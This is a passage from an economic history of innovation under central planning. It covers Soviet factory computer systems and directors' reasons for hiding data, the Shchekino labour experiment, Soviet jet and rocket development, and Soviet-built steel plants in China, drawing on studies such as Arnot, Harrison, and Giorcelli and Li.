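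With linked files, an inspector could compare the metal a factory received with the parts it produced and the wages it paid for making them. The CIA study says a system with automatic sensors and good analysis would leave a director "naked before his critics". This may be why few systems compared one set of figures with another and many printed simple lists.

A factory that reported honest figures could also lose supplies. Suppose a factory needs 1,000 tonnes of steel and its ministry cuts every request by 15 percent. The director can get about 1,000 tonnes by asking for 1,180, but gets only 850 by asking for the true amount worked out by the factory's computer. Something like this happened at the Barnaul Radio Factory in Siberia, which had one of the most admired computer systems in the country. The ministry kept cutting the factory's requests even when accurate computer reports supported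 them.

The evidence for concealment as a motive is mostly indirect. The study is based largely on Soviet publications, in which specialists complained of managers' "psychological barriers" but quoted no managers who admitted having something to hide. Directors also had some reason to want a computer. Ministries were becoming more demanding about the calculations behind supply requests, and a printout carried authority. A director who controlled the data could use the computer to defend even a padded request.

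The study found a clearer sign of distrust in the shared computer centres, which smaller enterprises could use instead of buying their own machines. The state planned about 200 centres, each serving up to 1,500 organisations. By the mid-1980s it had built perhaps two dozen, averaging about 30 subscribers each. One purpose of the centres was to give local and central authorities better information, so enterprises had good reason to keep their primary records off a computer that another organisation controlled.

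But ordinary incentives also kept customers away from the computing centres. Until at least 1981 an enterprise had to pay for outside computing from its administrative budget, which it was under orders to reduce. The centres had targets for the number of hours their machines ran each day, so they gained little by finishing a job quickly. A centre in Tallinn, Estonia, charged each user 90 to 135 roubles an hour for a terminal, even when several people were sharing the machine and each needed only minutes or seconds of its time.

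### Machines that broke down and lines that dropped out

Soviet computers were scarce and unreliable. In January 1970 the Soviet Union had about 5,500 working computers and the United States had 62,500, according to a census cited in *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017), a blog on computing history. Later designs for the national network called for nearly 25,000 computer centres. When Glushkov went to the Politburo, the country had less than one computer for every four planned centres, even counting those already in laboratories and army bases.

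Computers were more reliable by the mid-1980s, but the most common large models still broke down about once a week. Of the three ministries that made most of the computers, the radio ministry serviced less than 40 percent of its machines, the instrument ministry less than 12 percent, and the electronics ministry none. Given the breakdowns and poor service, a director who refused a computer may simply have been prudent.

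Soviet users could send data over ordinary telephone lines for only nine minutes in every hour, at a practical limit of 300 bits per second, and perhaps one character in a thousand arrived wrong. That allowed about 20,000 characters an hour, with about 20 errors. The annual plan of one electrical engineering factory in Moscow contained 4 million pieces of data. If each was five characters long, sending the whole plan once would have taken about 1,000 hours, or six weeks around the clock.

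Leased lines were ten to a hundred times more accurate, but a line from Moscow to Novosibirsk cost about 80,000 roubles a year, roughly the wages of 35 workers. Most factories sent their figures on paper, by telegraph or on magnetic tape.

The CIA study concludes that incentives were a bigger problem than equipment for computer use inside factories. Part of its evidence is that users had stopped naming hardware and software as their main concern. It also concludes that, although directors may have resisted connections between factories and ministries, the main obstacles to these were the communication lines, machines and software.

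There is some evidence against this second judgement. The director of an Armenian institute said that ministries' networks were carrying only 1 to 4 percent of the traffic they could handle, which suggests that better lines would not have helped much. According to the study, however, his figures call for caution because he was developing a regional system that competed with the ministries'.

Some Soviet networks did work. By 1985 the national airline's booking system had eight main computers and about 1,000 terminals, and a savings bank in Moscow had connected 3,000 terminals. Each system belonged to one organisation that needed it for its daily business, and booking clerks had no reason to hide empty seats. These networks show that Soviet engineers could solve the technical problems on a limited scale, but they do not show that the telephone system could have carried traffic from tens of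 thousands of factories.

The poor lines were also partly a result of political choices. The plans for OGAS included a new communications system, and leaders could have paid for the lines, as they did for other priorities, if they had wanted the network badly enough. But a united government would still have needed many years to build them, so the Soviet Union probably would not have had a working national network in the 1970s even without Garbuzov's speech.

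### Why process control spread faster

Factories accepted process-control computers much more readily than management systems. The following figures for newly installed systems come from the CIA study's yearly data. The management column includes some systems in regional offices but not those in the ministries.

| Period | Management systems | Process-control systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–70 | 225 | 170 |
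| 1971–75 | 1,577 | 564 |
| 1976–80 | 976 | 1,306 |
| 1981–85 | 894 | 2,611 |
| Total | 3,672 | 4,651 |

Installations of process-control systems more than tripled in the early 1970s and then roughly doubled in each of the next two periods. Installations of management systems jumped after the 1971 congress, then fell by more than 40 percent over the following decade, even as computers improved and became more plentiful. If poor hardware had been the main obstacle, both kinds of system should have spread faster as the hardware improved.

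Directors' wish to conceal information would explain the difference. A computer that controls a reactor's temperature does not give the ministry information about how much steel is in the warehouse. Such computers did collect exact production figures, which a director might fear, but those figures normally stayed on the shop floor. By the late 1970s designers were trying to connect the two kinds of system, so that measurements from the machines would flow into the factory's accounts. The study predicted that managers would resist these combined systems even more strongly. Few factories had one by 1985, but the technology was too new for the low number to be strong evidence of resistance.

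Process control was also easier to introduce. Engineers could design a system around one piece of equipment whose behaviour they understood, and could install it along with a new plant. It did not depend on clerks in several departments entering accurate data. The totals for process-control and management systems are not directly comparable, because a large chemical works could use many process-control systems but needed only one for management. The figures also partly reflect what officials ordered, since the state set targets for installing computers. The plan for 1986–90, for example, called for more than 5,000 new process-control systems.

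Easier engineering is only part of the explanation. Basic bookkeeping is among the simplest jobs for a computer, and large American companies replaced their punch-card machines with computers in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Soviet factories had fewer and worse computers and cheaper clerks, which explains some of the delay but not the fall in the number of new management systems after 1975, when most factories still had none.

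Another explanation is that management systems were of little use to a factory that could not act on their calculations. The television factory in Lvov, Ukraine, installed a system designed to time supplies to the minute, but the authorities planned deliveries only to within three or four months, and the amount of lost working time barely changed. In the oil industry, computers worked out the best production plans, but workers ignored these plans because their bonuses depended on the official ones. A process-control system, by contrast, could save fuel or raise output without requiring changes outside the factory.

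The tasks that factories gave their computers help a little to separate these explanations, because the same machines and programmers were available for every task. Factories readily used computers to list output and stocks, but much less to calculate how much they could produce. Of 22 planning models that specialists wrote for the construction industry, only two were in practical use a decade later. This fits with factories concealing their capacity, but lists are also easier to program, and many of the models left out real constraints, such as materials that never arrived.

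A system at the fisheries ministry avoided one of these problems. It calculated the best assignment for each trawler, but the ministry let captains choose plans that were 3 to 4 percent better than the traditional ones and 7 to 8 percent worse than the computer's best. This left the captains some reserve for bad weather or a broken winch. According to the CIA study, managers elsewhere were likely to accept such models more willingly if they had the same freedom.

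## The Shchekino experiment: letting a Soviet factory shed workers

Factory directors needed a reserve as much as the trawler captains did, and the most useful reserve was extra workers. These workers let a factory recover from a late delivery or a broken machine, but a factory that had them also had little use for equipment that would do their jobs.

In 1967 the Soviet government tried to change this at a chemical plant in Shchekino, a small town south of Moscow. It let the plant release workers and keep the money that would have paid them.

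### Why factories kept spare workers

Factories kept spare workers partly because the wage fund shrank when workers left. The Soviet economist T. Baranenkova listed further reasons to overstate staffing needs in an article translated in *USSR Report* (1980), a series from the US government's JPRS. The number of employees also helped determine a factory's bonus fund and its money for housing and social facilities. In machine building and metalworking, it affected managers' salaries.

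Spare workers also protected a factory against bad planning. Suppose 100 workers can just meet a monthly target in four weeks. If the materials arrive a week late, the factory needs about 133 workers to meet the target in the remaining three weeks. In an ordinary month the extra 33 are surplus, but a director who lets them go will miss the target the next time a supplier is late.

Hoarding made labour scarce, which gave directors a further reason to hoard, because they might never be able to replace a good welder they released. By Baranenkova's figures, enterprises planned for over 2 million more industrial workers in 1978 than there were.

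All this weakened demand for labour-saving machines, even where they would have paid for themselves quickly. Baranenkova cites a Ukrainian estimate that a million roubles of new equipment would free 137 workers in machining but 476 in transport and materials handling. At 150 roubles a month, 476 workers earn about 857,000 roubles a year, so the handling equipment would pay for itself in about 14 months, leaving aside its running costs. Yet only a fifth of enterprises' equipment went to such auxiliary work. Suitable machinery was hard to get, and under the ordinary wage rules a factory had little to gain from it.

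### Job rights and the trade unions

The Soviet constitution guaranteed everyone work, and labour law also protected people in their existing jobs. From 1958 a director needed the consent of the factory's trade union committee to dismiss a worker. Management and the committee had to find new work for anyone whose job disappeared, and a worker who objected could go to court.

David Granick, an economist who studied Soviet managers' bonuses and careers, thought this protection explained a great deal. In *Job Rights in the Soviet Union*, he proposed that Soviet leaders put two conditions ahead of most other objectives: employees' right to keep their existing jobs, and "overfull" employment, with more vacancies than job seekers in every region. An earlier paper, Granick (1979), described three drawbacks of these conditions: weaker incentives for productivity, a poor match between the goods factories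 made and those consumers or leaders wanted, and the growth of private markets outside the plan.

The rival explanation is that the economy was overheated. Employers in a capitalist boom also dismiss few people, because replacements are hard to find. The Shchekino experiment offers some evidence on this. The leaders let a plant take away workers' existing jobs but still insisted that those workers have work somewhere, so they were willing to weaken the first of Granick's two conditions to get more output. However, they ran little risk, because labour was so scarce that most of those affected could easily find other jobs.

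Soviet unions had little say in such decisions. They had some independence in the 1920s, and *Soviet Trade Unions* (Deutscher, 1950) describes almost permanent friction between them and the state. Stalin removed their leader, Mikhail Tomsky, in 1929. From then on the unions could not in practice call strikes or bargain freely over pay, unlike the independent unions that later opposed computers in India's banks. They ran social insurance, allocated places at holiday resorts and helped to settle disputes. The right to consent to dismissals was one of their few formal powers over management.

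At Shchekino the unions took management's side. The national trade union council helped design the experiment. Later rules required an enterprise to get its union committee's agreement before adopting the method, but Arnot (1985), in *The Shchekino Experiment*, treats this requirement as a formality and found no mention of a committee that refused.

Individual workers who complained did better. Of the 515 people the plant released in the first year, seven appealed to the union, which accepted only three of their dismissals. One of those three workers then won reinstatement in court. Five of the seven therefore apparently succeeded, which suggests that the protection worked for those who used it. Arnot suspects that far more people were unhappy than appealed.

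### The 1967 rules

Kosygin, the prime minister, ordered the experiment in March 1967, and Petr Sharov, the plant's director, agreed to take part. That spring the plant's personnel managers asked the ministry for permission to hire another 400 workers just to keep the plant running, but in August the plant began to release workers instead.

The authorities fixed the wage fund at its 1967 level from 1968 to 1970 and promised stable output targets. In return, the plant agreed to release 1,000 workers by the end of 1970. Half of the wages saved went to the head of the workshop that saved them, and half to a central fund under the director. The workshop head and the director could use the money to raise the pay of people who took on a second job, looked after more machines or accepted more responsibility. A person's pay could rise by at most 30 percent of the basic wage.

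A factory of 1,000 workers that released 50 of them would normally lose about 7,500 roubles a month. Under the Shchekino rules it would keep the money, enough to give 500 of the remaining workers 15 roubles more each month.

The plant set up a dozen commissions to look for surplus jobs. In a typical case that Arnot describes, ten operators were tending ten machines, with a lot of idle time. Six of them took over all ten machines and the other four left. If each operator had earned 120 roubles a month, the workshop's half of the saving would have been 240 roubles, enough to give all six the maximum rise of 36.

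Laboratory staff cut chemical tests in ammonia production from five or six per shift to two or three. In the methanol workshop, the workers suggested that everyone learn to run more than one control panel, which allowed the plant to release eight people.

Few workers received close to the maximum. By the beginning of 1969 the plant had paid out only about 40 percent of the savings, to a little over a third of its workforce. The average payment was about 12 roubles a month, or 9 percent of the average wage. At the official price, that would buy six kilograms of beef, when it was available.

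### How much did reorganisation achieve?

Sharov reported that within four years the plant had released 1,039 of its 6,800 workers and that labour productivity had risen by 226 percent. The plant rehired 501 of the released workers to fill vacancies and sent 220 to a new synthetic-fibre factory nearby. Of the first 800 people released, 96 left of their own accord, the plant laid off 50 outright, and smaller numbers joined the army or went to study.

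The experiment was much easier because the fibre factory needed several thousand workers just as Shchekino was releasing its own. Shleifer and Vishny's model of politicians who value jobs would predict little resistance here, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen in a town with only one employer.

Sharov's figures differ from those in other Soviet sources. Arnot finds that the plant had already released 1,039 people by January 1970 and 1,175 by the end of that year. Arnot also gives a much smaller rise in productivity, 140 percent between 1966 and 1970, which is easier to reconcile with the doubling of the plant's output over the same period. Doubling output with about a sixth fewer workers raises output per worker by roughly 140 percent. For a rise of 226 percent, output would have had to grow to about 2.7 times its 1966 level. Even the lower figure may be too high if it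 leaves out released workers who took other jobs at the plant.

If output had not changed, losing a sixth of the workforce would have raised output per worker by only about 20 percent, so most of the improvement must have come from whatever doubled the output. Better discipline helped a little. Lost working time fell from 1,276 hours a day in 1966 to 363 in 1970, a saving of only about eight minutes a day for each of the 6,800 workers.

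New equipment probably contributed much more to the rise in productivity than the new wage rules did. The plant was expanding, and Arnot notes that the machinery it added in 1968 and 1969 would normally have required 20 percent more repair staff. The wage rules do not explain the whole rise, although enthusiastic accounts of the experiment tended to credit them with all of it.

New machines did little, however, to reduce the number of jobs. The table shows why the plant released 1,334 manual workers between 1967 and 1980. The plant also released 466 engineers and technicians.

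| How the plant saved the job | Workers released | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Combining jobs, new work norms and wider areas of responsibility | 725 | 54% |
| Centralising repair and other auxiliary work | 198 | 15% |
| Reorganising laboratory work | 154 | 12% |
| Mechanising manual work | 71 | 5% |
| Automating production processes | 67 | 5% |
| Other measures | 119 | 9% |

Mechanisation and automation accounted for only about one in ten of the jobs cut. The plant cut the rest by reassigning tasks, which shows how many workers it had been keeping in reserve. It still had many more workers than it needed. A year into the experiment, it installed equipment similar to that used by Dutch and Italian chemical firms. The plans specified 278 operators and technicians, but Shchekino employed 806.

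### Money or fear?

Soviet commentators mostly credited the bonuses for the early success. Arnot thinks this unlikely, because the payments were small, most workers got none, and extra roubles were of limited use when there was little to buy. In Arnot's view, people worked harder because for the first time they might lose their jobs. Managers released the least useful workers, so a record of drunkenness or absence put a worker's job at risk. Workers at the plant likened the experiment to a train, speaking of colleagues who had "fallen under" it.

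Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The proportion of workers who quit fell from 17.3 to 10.4 percent within a year, and idle time halved, though higher pay could also have persuaded people to stay. Arnot adds that in the first group of enterprises to use the method, productivity gains followed staff cuts more closely than pay rises. This is weak support, because cutting staff raises output per worker by simple arithmetic, whether or not anyone is afraid. Arnot concedes that the data are too fragmentary to settle the matter.

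Fear and bonuses would both have become weaker incentives over time, because each round of releases left fewer surplus workers. That meant less money to share out and less risk of being released for those who remained. The plant released over 1,000 people in the first 27 months and only about 500 in the next eight years.

### When the plant wanted new machines

After making the easy staff cuts, the plant needed better equipment to keep reducing its workforce. In October 1969 the Party's Central Committee issued a decree, published in *Pravda* under the headline "More Production, Fewer Workers", that praised the experiment, urged other enterprises to copy it, and called for more mechanisation and automation.

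Some new equipment did replace workers. Automatic gas analysers eliminated eight jobs, and new machines for making formalin, a chemical used in plastics, eliminated 25. One workshop went from 120 workers to 60.

But the plant could not simply buy the machines it wanted. It had agreed to raise productivity by 62 percent between 1971 and 1975 and to cut its workforce by another 9.6 percent, on the understanding that the state would modernise its workshops. According to Arnot, the chemical ministry took two years to approve the plans, and then builders missed their deadlines because materials arrived late or not at all. One important workshop reopened but shut down again after a month. In 1976 the plant missed its production targets, and its workers lost part of their bonuses.

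The wage rules gave directors a reason to want labour-saving machines, but the same ministries and suppliers still decided whether those machines arrived.

### What the ministries took back

By late 1975, over 400 enterprises had used the method to release about 47,000 workers. By 1978, some version of it covered 9,600 enterprises and groups of enterprises, which employed 15.5 million workers. In the early 1980s, coverage grew to more than 11,000 enterprises and 21 million workers.

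Most of these enterprises had adopted only parts of the method. Only about 1,200 were using all of it in the late 1970s, according to JPRS's translation of Baranenkova. A 1973 wage reform had let any enterprise pay people extra for combining jobs without adopting the rest of the method. Baranenkova found that the reform had no substantial effect on the number of workers released, because managers often made changes in a few workshops with little preparation.

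In 1978 the enterprises using some version of the Shchekino method released over 180,000 workers, or 1.2 percent of their workforce. At least 340,000 workers in the same enterprises took on an additional occupation, so managers were apparently more willing to pay for extra duties than to remove the people who had been doing them.

The method also rewarded the wrong factories. An enterprise that had hoarded workers could release them and share out a large sum, while one that already ran efficiently had little to gain. Seven petrochemical enterprises in Bashkiria, near the Urals, tried to correct this by scaling the rewards to each enterprise's performance, but the national rules did not solve the problem.

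A director also had to believe that the ministry would leave the savings alone, and at Shchekino it did not. Between 1970 and 1975 officials "corrected" the plant's wage fund seventeen times and removed 4 million roubles. In the first four years of the five-year plan, productivity rose by 34 percent but average wages rose by only 7 percent, compared with the 23 percent promised over all five years. In 1975, when new basic wage rates came in, the plant had to cancel extra payments to 1,700 workers.

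Output targets also rose, so the ratchet effect returned. It was now more dangerous because Shchekino had fewer spare workers to help it meet a higher target. Skilled employees began to leave for nearby plants with similar pay and less pressure. Arnot reports that by the experiment's tenth anniversary, the model enterprise had become one of the laggards of its region.

The ministry officials who took Shchekino's savings were responsible for the output of a whole industry. If they had a new factory to staff and no money for wages, those savings were an obvious source. They also had to cope with sudden changes to their own plans, which was easier if their factories had workers to spare. But other directors could see what happened to a plant that gave up its reserves. The Soviet economist Abel Aganbegyan summed up the lesson as "initiative is punishable".

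The government responded by amending the instructions, eight times in ten years by Baranenkova's count. The 1977 version required enterprises to judge their staffing against industry-wide standards, many of which did not exist yet, and officials dropped the requirement the following year. In an interview, the minister for the chemical industry admitted that he did not fully understand one of his ministry's documents on the method.

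### A failed reform or a lasting change?

Western economists who studied the method in the 1980s were sceptical. Arnot argues that it could never have worked throughout the economy, because it made enterprises that adopted it more likely to miss their targets and did not penalise those that refused. Shchekino's success brought it neither customers nor investment, whereas a capitalist firm that cuts its costs can take business from its rivals.

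Rutland (1984), in *The Shchekino method and the struggle to raise labour productivity*, also had doubts about the method, but argued that it had not brought unemployment to the Soviet Union. Arnot agreed that it had not, but thought the method could succeed in the long run only if unemployment returned and failing enterprises could close.

In *Making Socialism Work*, Nealy (2022) draws on national and regional archives to argue that Soviet industry was more adaptable than its critics supposed, and that by the mid-1960s its factories had many features of flexible production, in which workers move between several tasks. Much of this is easy to miss in official decrees. In the 1970s, for instance, the minister for iron and steel said that his enterprises used the Shchekino method widely, even though most had not officially adopted it. The practice also outlived the Soviet Union, and Russia's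 2001 labour code includes rules on combining jobs.

Nealy's and Arnot's accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Nealy traces how far the Shchekino practices spread, while Arnot asks whether they changed the planning system. An electrician who also drives a lorry for extra pay supports Nealy's argument, but the factory may still be hoarding drivers.

The productivity figures are also inconclusive. In 1978 output per worker rose by 5.5 percent in enterprises that used some version of the method and by 3.6 percent in industry as a whole, a sizeable difference for one year. But the difference may be partly due to which enterprises adopted the method. Many early adopters were in chemicals and oil refining, industries that were receiving new equipment anyway.

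## Where planners pushed new technology: Soviet weapons and Soviet-built plants in China

While Shchekino waited two years for a ministry to approve its new equipment, other Soviet factories were building missiles that could reach the United States. Those factories were also state-owned and had targets to meet. In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped China, another planned economy, build steel plants with blast furnaces more modern than those in some Soviet works. Both cases suggest that central planning does not always suppress new technology.

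### What was different about weapons

Soviet leaders could judge a fighter aircraft against the American ones it might have to face, and no director or ministry could bargain over that standard. They had no such standard for tractors, which had no foreign competitors. Leaders also had a strong personal reason to avoid losing a war.

The defence ministry also had more power over its suppliers than civilian customers did. Arms factories had a monopoly and at first used it to skimp on quality, according to *Quantity Versus Quality in the Soviet Market for Weapons*. The ministry responded by placing agents in the factories who could check weapons and reject bad ones. Harrison and Simonov, in *Voenpriemka*, trace this system to the 1930s, when the army and industry were in fierce conflict. Suppose a factory had a monthly target of 100 engines and made 100, but 20 were faulty. A civilian customer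 would probably have had to take all 100, and the factory would have met its target. If a military inspector rejected the 20, the factory would miss it. Markevich and Harrison (2006), in *Quality, experience, and monopoly*, add that the ministry tested goods before buying and held back purchases, though these methods had limits.

Defence projects also had first claim on scarce materials and skilled engineers. A director who needed a special alloy for a new missile was more likely to get it than one who needed it for a new pump. If a supplier in another ministry failed to deliver, someone in the Politburo might ask why. Defence projects had all these advantages at once, so we can't tell from the Soviet record how much each one contributed.

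Arms factories, like civilian ones, preferred long, undisturbed production runs to new products. Designers had to find allies in the army or government to overcome the factories' resistance.

### Rival designers and the jet engine

By the 1930s, propeller aircraft with piston engines were approaching the limits of their speed and altitude. Harrison (2004), in *A Soviet Quasi-Market for Inventions*, used declassified archives to follow the Soviet search for a replacement engine from 1932 to 1946. One candidate was the rocket, which carries its own oxygen and works at any altitude but burns its fuel very quickly. Another was the turbojet, which draws in air, compresses it and burns fuel in it. The hot gas drives the compressor on its way out and pushes the aircraft forward.

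It was unclear whether a turbojet would work. The US National Academy of Sciences declared it infeasible in June 1940, although a German one had flown the year before. Soviet officials knew less than the engineers, so they could not just order the right engine. Instead, designers proposed projects and competed for money from the army and the industrial ministries. Harrison calls this a quasi-market, meaning that state bodies bargained with one another under rules that the state could change. He counts 18 major projects in about 15 organisations.

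Arkhip Lyulka, who later built the first Soviet turbojet, began work on the idea in Kharkov in 1936. His superiors refused to back him and sent him to Moscow, where he got a little money but not enough technical help. In 1938 he managed to see the minister for the defence industry, who offered him facilities in Leningrad. When the air force failed to sponsor the engine, he wrote to the prime minister. He received proper funding at the end of 1939. A designer turned down by one official could therefore try another. Some designers started work without approval, using resources meant for other projects, and then used the first results to ask for it.

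Qian and Xu predict that a central bureaucracy will run few projects in parallel when officials cannot tell which is best. Harrison thinks the Soviet Union may have explored unusually many alternatives to the turbojet at once. This is evidence against the prediction, although Soviet designers could approach several funders, which made the system less centralised than the one in Qian and Xu's theory.

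The results were less impressive. By 1945 Lyulka's engine had reached roughly the stage that Frank Whittle's British engine had reached in 1939. The Soviet Union copied German engines and bought 55 from Rolls-Royce, and the MiG-15, its most famous early jet fighter, used a Rolls-Royce design. Harrison estimates that the Soviet effort cost hardly more than $10 million, while Germany spent about $200 million developing the V-1 flying bomb and ten times that on the V-2 rocket. Given so little money, the delay is weak evidence against planning. The Soviet system did keep an uncertain idea alive for a decade, but the jet engine is hardly a triumph for planning, because the country then caught up largely by copying.

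### How foreign threats helped and hurt

Designers knew that foreign progress was a good argument for more funding. In 1939 the director of the main rocket institute used a three-year-old article from an Italian naval journal to ask for more funds and staff, and for a trip to an arms exhibition in New York. He cited it again the following year. If designers found nothing in the foreign press, they argued that other countries must be working in secret.

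In 1944, as Germany brought jets and missiles into combat, Stalin's government made jet propulsion a priority. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's prediction that foreign threats make rulers less likely to block new technology.

But an immediate threat could also delay a technology that needed years of work. In June 1938 officials suspended work on a rocket-powered glider by Sergei Korolev, the future head of the Soviet space programme, to concentrate on weapons that the army could use sooner. Within days of the German invasion in 1941, they put aside Lyulka's turbojet, which would take six years to finish, in favour of a rocket fighter. The fighter project ended in disaster in early 1943. Lyulka got back to his engine only after writing to Stalin in May 1942.

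### Failed projects and arrested designers

Military research suffered from soft budget constraints too. Designers had reason to promise too much and ask for too little money at the outset, because the army was less likely to stop a project once it had paid for part of it. One rocket bureau, KB-7, worked for three years without supplying the army with any weapons. *The Political Economy of a Soviet Military R&D Failure* (Harrison 2002) examines another unsuccessful project, a seven-year attempt to power aircraft with steam turbines.

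Some failures were unavoidable, since nobody could know in advance which engine would work. But officials also had trouble controlling the number of projects. In 1942 the head of the main rocket institute complained that one department had 10 engineers and 26 research topics.

When officials lost patience, they acted abruptly. In 1939 the army withdrew 40 million of the 52.5 million roubles it had agreed to spend on ammunition research, although the institutes saved some of their projects. The secret police had already arrested many of the leading rocket designers. They shot Georgy Langemak, who had developed the rocket launcher later known as the Katyusha, and sent Korolev to a labour camp. Harrison argues that such punishments partly made up for the state's inability to stop funding bad projects.

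However, terror was a poor way to choose between projects. Langemak's weapon became one of the most successful of the war, and a rival took public credit for it. Designers also learned to denounce one another. The head of KB-7 sent Stalin accusations against the director of a competing institute and was later arrested himself. Marshal Tukhachevsky, the army's chief patron of rocket research, was executed in 1937, and jet aviation then had no powerful sponsor until 1943.

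### Why designers kept inventing

Soviet designers had good pay and could live in Moscow, but the state could take both away at any time. Harrison thinks curiosity and the wish to be first mattered more to them. Other engineers would remember who had built the first jet engine, whatever the state did later. Designers hid their work from rivals and were reluctant to copy foreign machines. Once the Germans and British had solved the main problems, the government had to offer very large prizes. In 1948 Lyulka received 600,000 roubles, about 100 months' pay.

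The prizes are not decisive evidence, because the government also wanted jets much more urgently after the war. But Harrison's explanation does account for the slow spread of new technology. The desire to be first can motivate an engineer to invent a machine, but it gives a steelworks no reason to install the fiftieth copy. It can even lead inventors to keep technology from others. Vladimir Uvarov, who was developing a gas turbine for aircraft, kept naval designers away from his work by claiming it was too secret to share.

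### Sputnik and its limits

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Korolev's bureau had designed its rocket, the R-7, to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Korolev had proposed a satellite in 1954, and the government backed the idea after the Americans announced plans for one in 1955. When the scientific satellite he had planned fell behind schedule, he feared that the Americans would launch one first and obtained permission to launch a simple 84-kilogram metal sphere instead.

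The Soviet Union, a planned economy, was the first country to launch a satellite. As with the jet engine, the idea came from a designer rather than a planner, and competition with a foreign rival helped him get it approved. The state had already paid for the missile, which was the expensive part, so adding a satellite cost comparatively little.

Competition between bureaus sometimes worked less well. In the 1960s Korolev and Valentin Glushko, the leading designer of rocket engines, could not agree on the fuel for a Moon rocket, so Korolev turned to a bureau with much less experience of large rocket engines. The resulting rocket, the N1, failed in all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972. The dispute was only one cause, as the programme also started late and had less money than its American rival.

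Military technology sometimes reached civilians quickly. The Tu-104, an airliner based on a bomber, began carrying passengers in 1956, when no other country had a jet airliner in service. But the same bureau designed both aircraft, so the technology did not have to move between organisations. Ordinary factories gained much less from military technology. Soviet industry fell further behind the West in computers and electronics, although the armed forces had worked in both fields for decades. Secrecy made it hard for civilian engineers to learn from military ones, and a civilian factory that learned of a better component might not have been able to get it.

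Gustafson (1981), in *Selling the Russians the Rope?*, found a similar division in how the Soviet Union used foreign technology. Military industry and a few other favoured sectors learned from it well, while the lagging sectors that imported most of it learned poorly. Gustafson also writes that Soviet officials increasingly recognised that concentrating resources on a few projects could not raise productivity across the whole economy.

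The military record makes it hard to blame state ownership alone for slow civilian innovation, because the state also owned the weapons factories. Those factories had different incentives, but military planners also had an easier question to answer, because they knew they wanted a missile with a longer range and could measure the range. Hungarian officials in 1974 could not have run a similar test to find out how many people would want Jánosi's floppy disk.

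### The 156 Projects in China

Chinese leaders in the 1950s knew what they wanted to build because much of it already existed in the Soviet Union. Under a 1950 treaty, the Soviet Union agreed to help China build copies of whole Soviet factories. The programme became known as the 156 Projects, although China completed somewhat fewer than 156. Its total value was about 46 percent of China's 1949 GDP, and almost half of the money went to steel.

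The Soviet Union was supposed to send each plant modern machinery and then experts, who would train its engineers, supervisors and technicians for about three years. Both usually arrived late. Fires, floods and railway accidents destroyed equipment, the experts first had to learn to use the new machines themselves, and their translators needed time to learn Chinese. The plants started work with old Chinese equipment while they waited. In July 1960, after a political quarrel, the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped the deliveries.

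*Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2021) uses this interruption to measure the value of Soviet help. Plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were all supposed to copy the same Soviet blast furnace plant. Baotou received both the furnace and the training. Tangshan received the furnace, but the Soviet experts had to go home before they arrived. A fire destroyed the furnace meant for Taiyuan, and the Soviet Union never replaced it.

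The same thing happened across the steel industry. Giorcelli and Li followed 304 steel plants for about 40 years and compared their output in tons.

| What the plant had received | Number of plants | Steel output |
|---|---|---|
| No Soviet help | 115 | Baseline |
| Equipment only | 91 | 12% above plants without help after seven years, but no clear difference after 20 |
| Equipment and training | 98 | 8% above plants with equipment only after two years, 19% after 20 and 49% after 40 |

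The comparison is useful only if the plants that got the most help were not already the best. Giorcelli and Li found no significant differences between the three groups in output, productivity or staffing before the transfers, and output had followed similar trends. The government later gave the plants similar inputs and loans. The figures come from internal industry reports, and directors had some reason to exaggerate, but the steel went to other state factories, which could check how much had arrived.

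### What the training changed

Soviet experts taught the Chinese engineers to take regular samples of hot metal, which cut the time needed to check its chemical composition from 50 minutes to two. They also taught the engineers to service machines before they broke down. Plants with trained staff scrapped less steel, and their customers rejected less of it.

In the 1960s and 1970s these plants were also more likely to adopt the oxygen process and continuous casting, the two technologies that spread slowly in Soviet steelworks. The government decided on large investments, but the 304 plants could keep 7 to 16 percent of their profits and spend some of that on new equipment. By Giorcelli and Li's figures, an average plant kept about 8 to 18 million yuan a year. Developing the oxygen process cost about 26 million yuan at one large steelmaker and building a continuous casting machine about 44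 million, so an average plant would have needed four to nine years of retained profits to pay for both.

The plants that had received only equipment worked under the same rules and kept similar shares of their profits, yet they were no more likely to adopt these processes than plants that had received nothing. Incentives therefore cannot fully explain how planned enterprises treated new technology, since a director may have the money and a reason to modernise but lack engineers who know how.

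The study does not show that planning worked better than a market would have, since all three groups were state plants in the same planned economy. Much of the long-run benefit also came after China began market reforms in 1978. Twenty years after the transfers, around when the reforms began, trained plants were 19 percent ahead of those with equipment only. After 40 years, they were 49 percent ahead. During the reform period, the trained plants also exported about a third more steel to the West.

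Giorcelli and Li estimate that between 1952 and 1978 the projects' benefits were about 2.5 times their costs. The estimate is rough because it treats a yuan earned in 1978 as worth the same as one spent in 1953. If all the building costs came at the start and later gains are discounted by 10 percent a year, the ratio falls to about 1.3. The estimate also accounts for harm to agriculture only through agriculture's shrinking share of the economy. On the other hand, it may count some costs twice, because it adds the Soviet loan to the value of the projects.

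### The places around the plants

Heblich, Seror and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial clusters in the long run*, studied how the plants affected the places where China built them. They compared 98 counties close to the plants with 98 similar counties. Chinese planners had wanted to protect the plants from American bombers, so they favoured sites that Soviet and North Korean air bases could help to defend. The comparison relies on this military reason for choosing sites, which had little to do with how well each county would have grown anyway.

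In 1982 the counties near the Soviet-built plants were 80 percent more productive than the others. By 2010 they were 20 percent less productive, even though most of the plants were still doing well. The weakness was in the surrounding firms, many of which had come to depend on the big plant as a supplier or customer and did little to innovate. People who might have started new businesses often did so elsewhere.

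Giorcelli and Li found that firms linked to the trained plants produced about 20 percent more than firms linked to plants that had received only equipment. This finding and that of Heblich and colleagues can both be true, because Giorcelli and Li compared places that all had a Soviet-designed plant, while Heblich and colleagues compared such places with others that had none. A steelworks with trained staff could help its suppliers more than one that had received only equipment, and its county could still end up behind a county that had never had a steelworks.

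The planners succeeded in copying a known technology, but their choice of industry left these counties less able to develop new ones. Much of the decline came after the reforms, so central planning cannot be the whole explanation. By then private firms were free to enter other industries, but fewer did so in these counties.

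## The British Post Office and the telephone, 1880 to 1912

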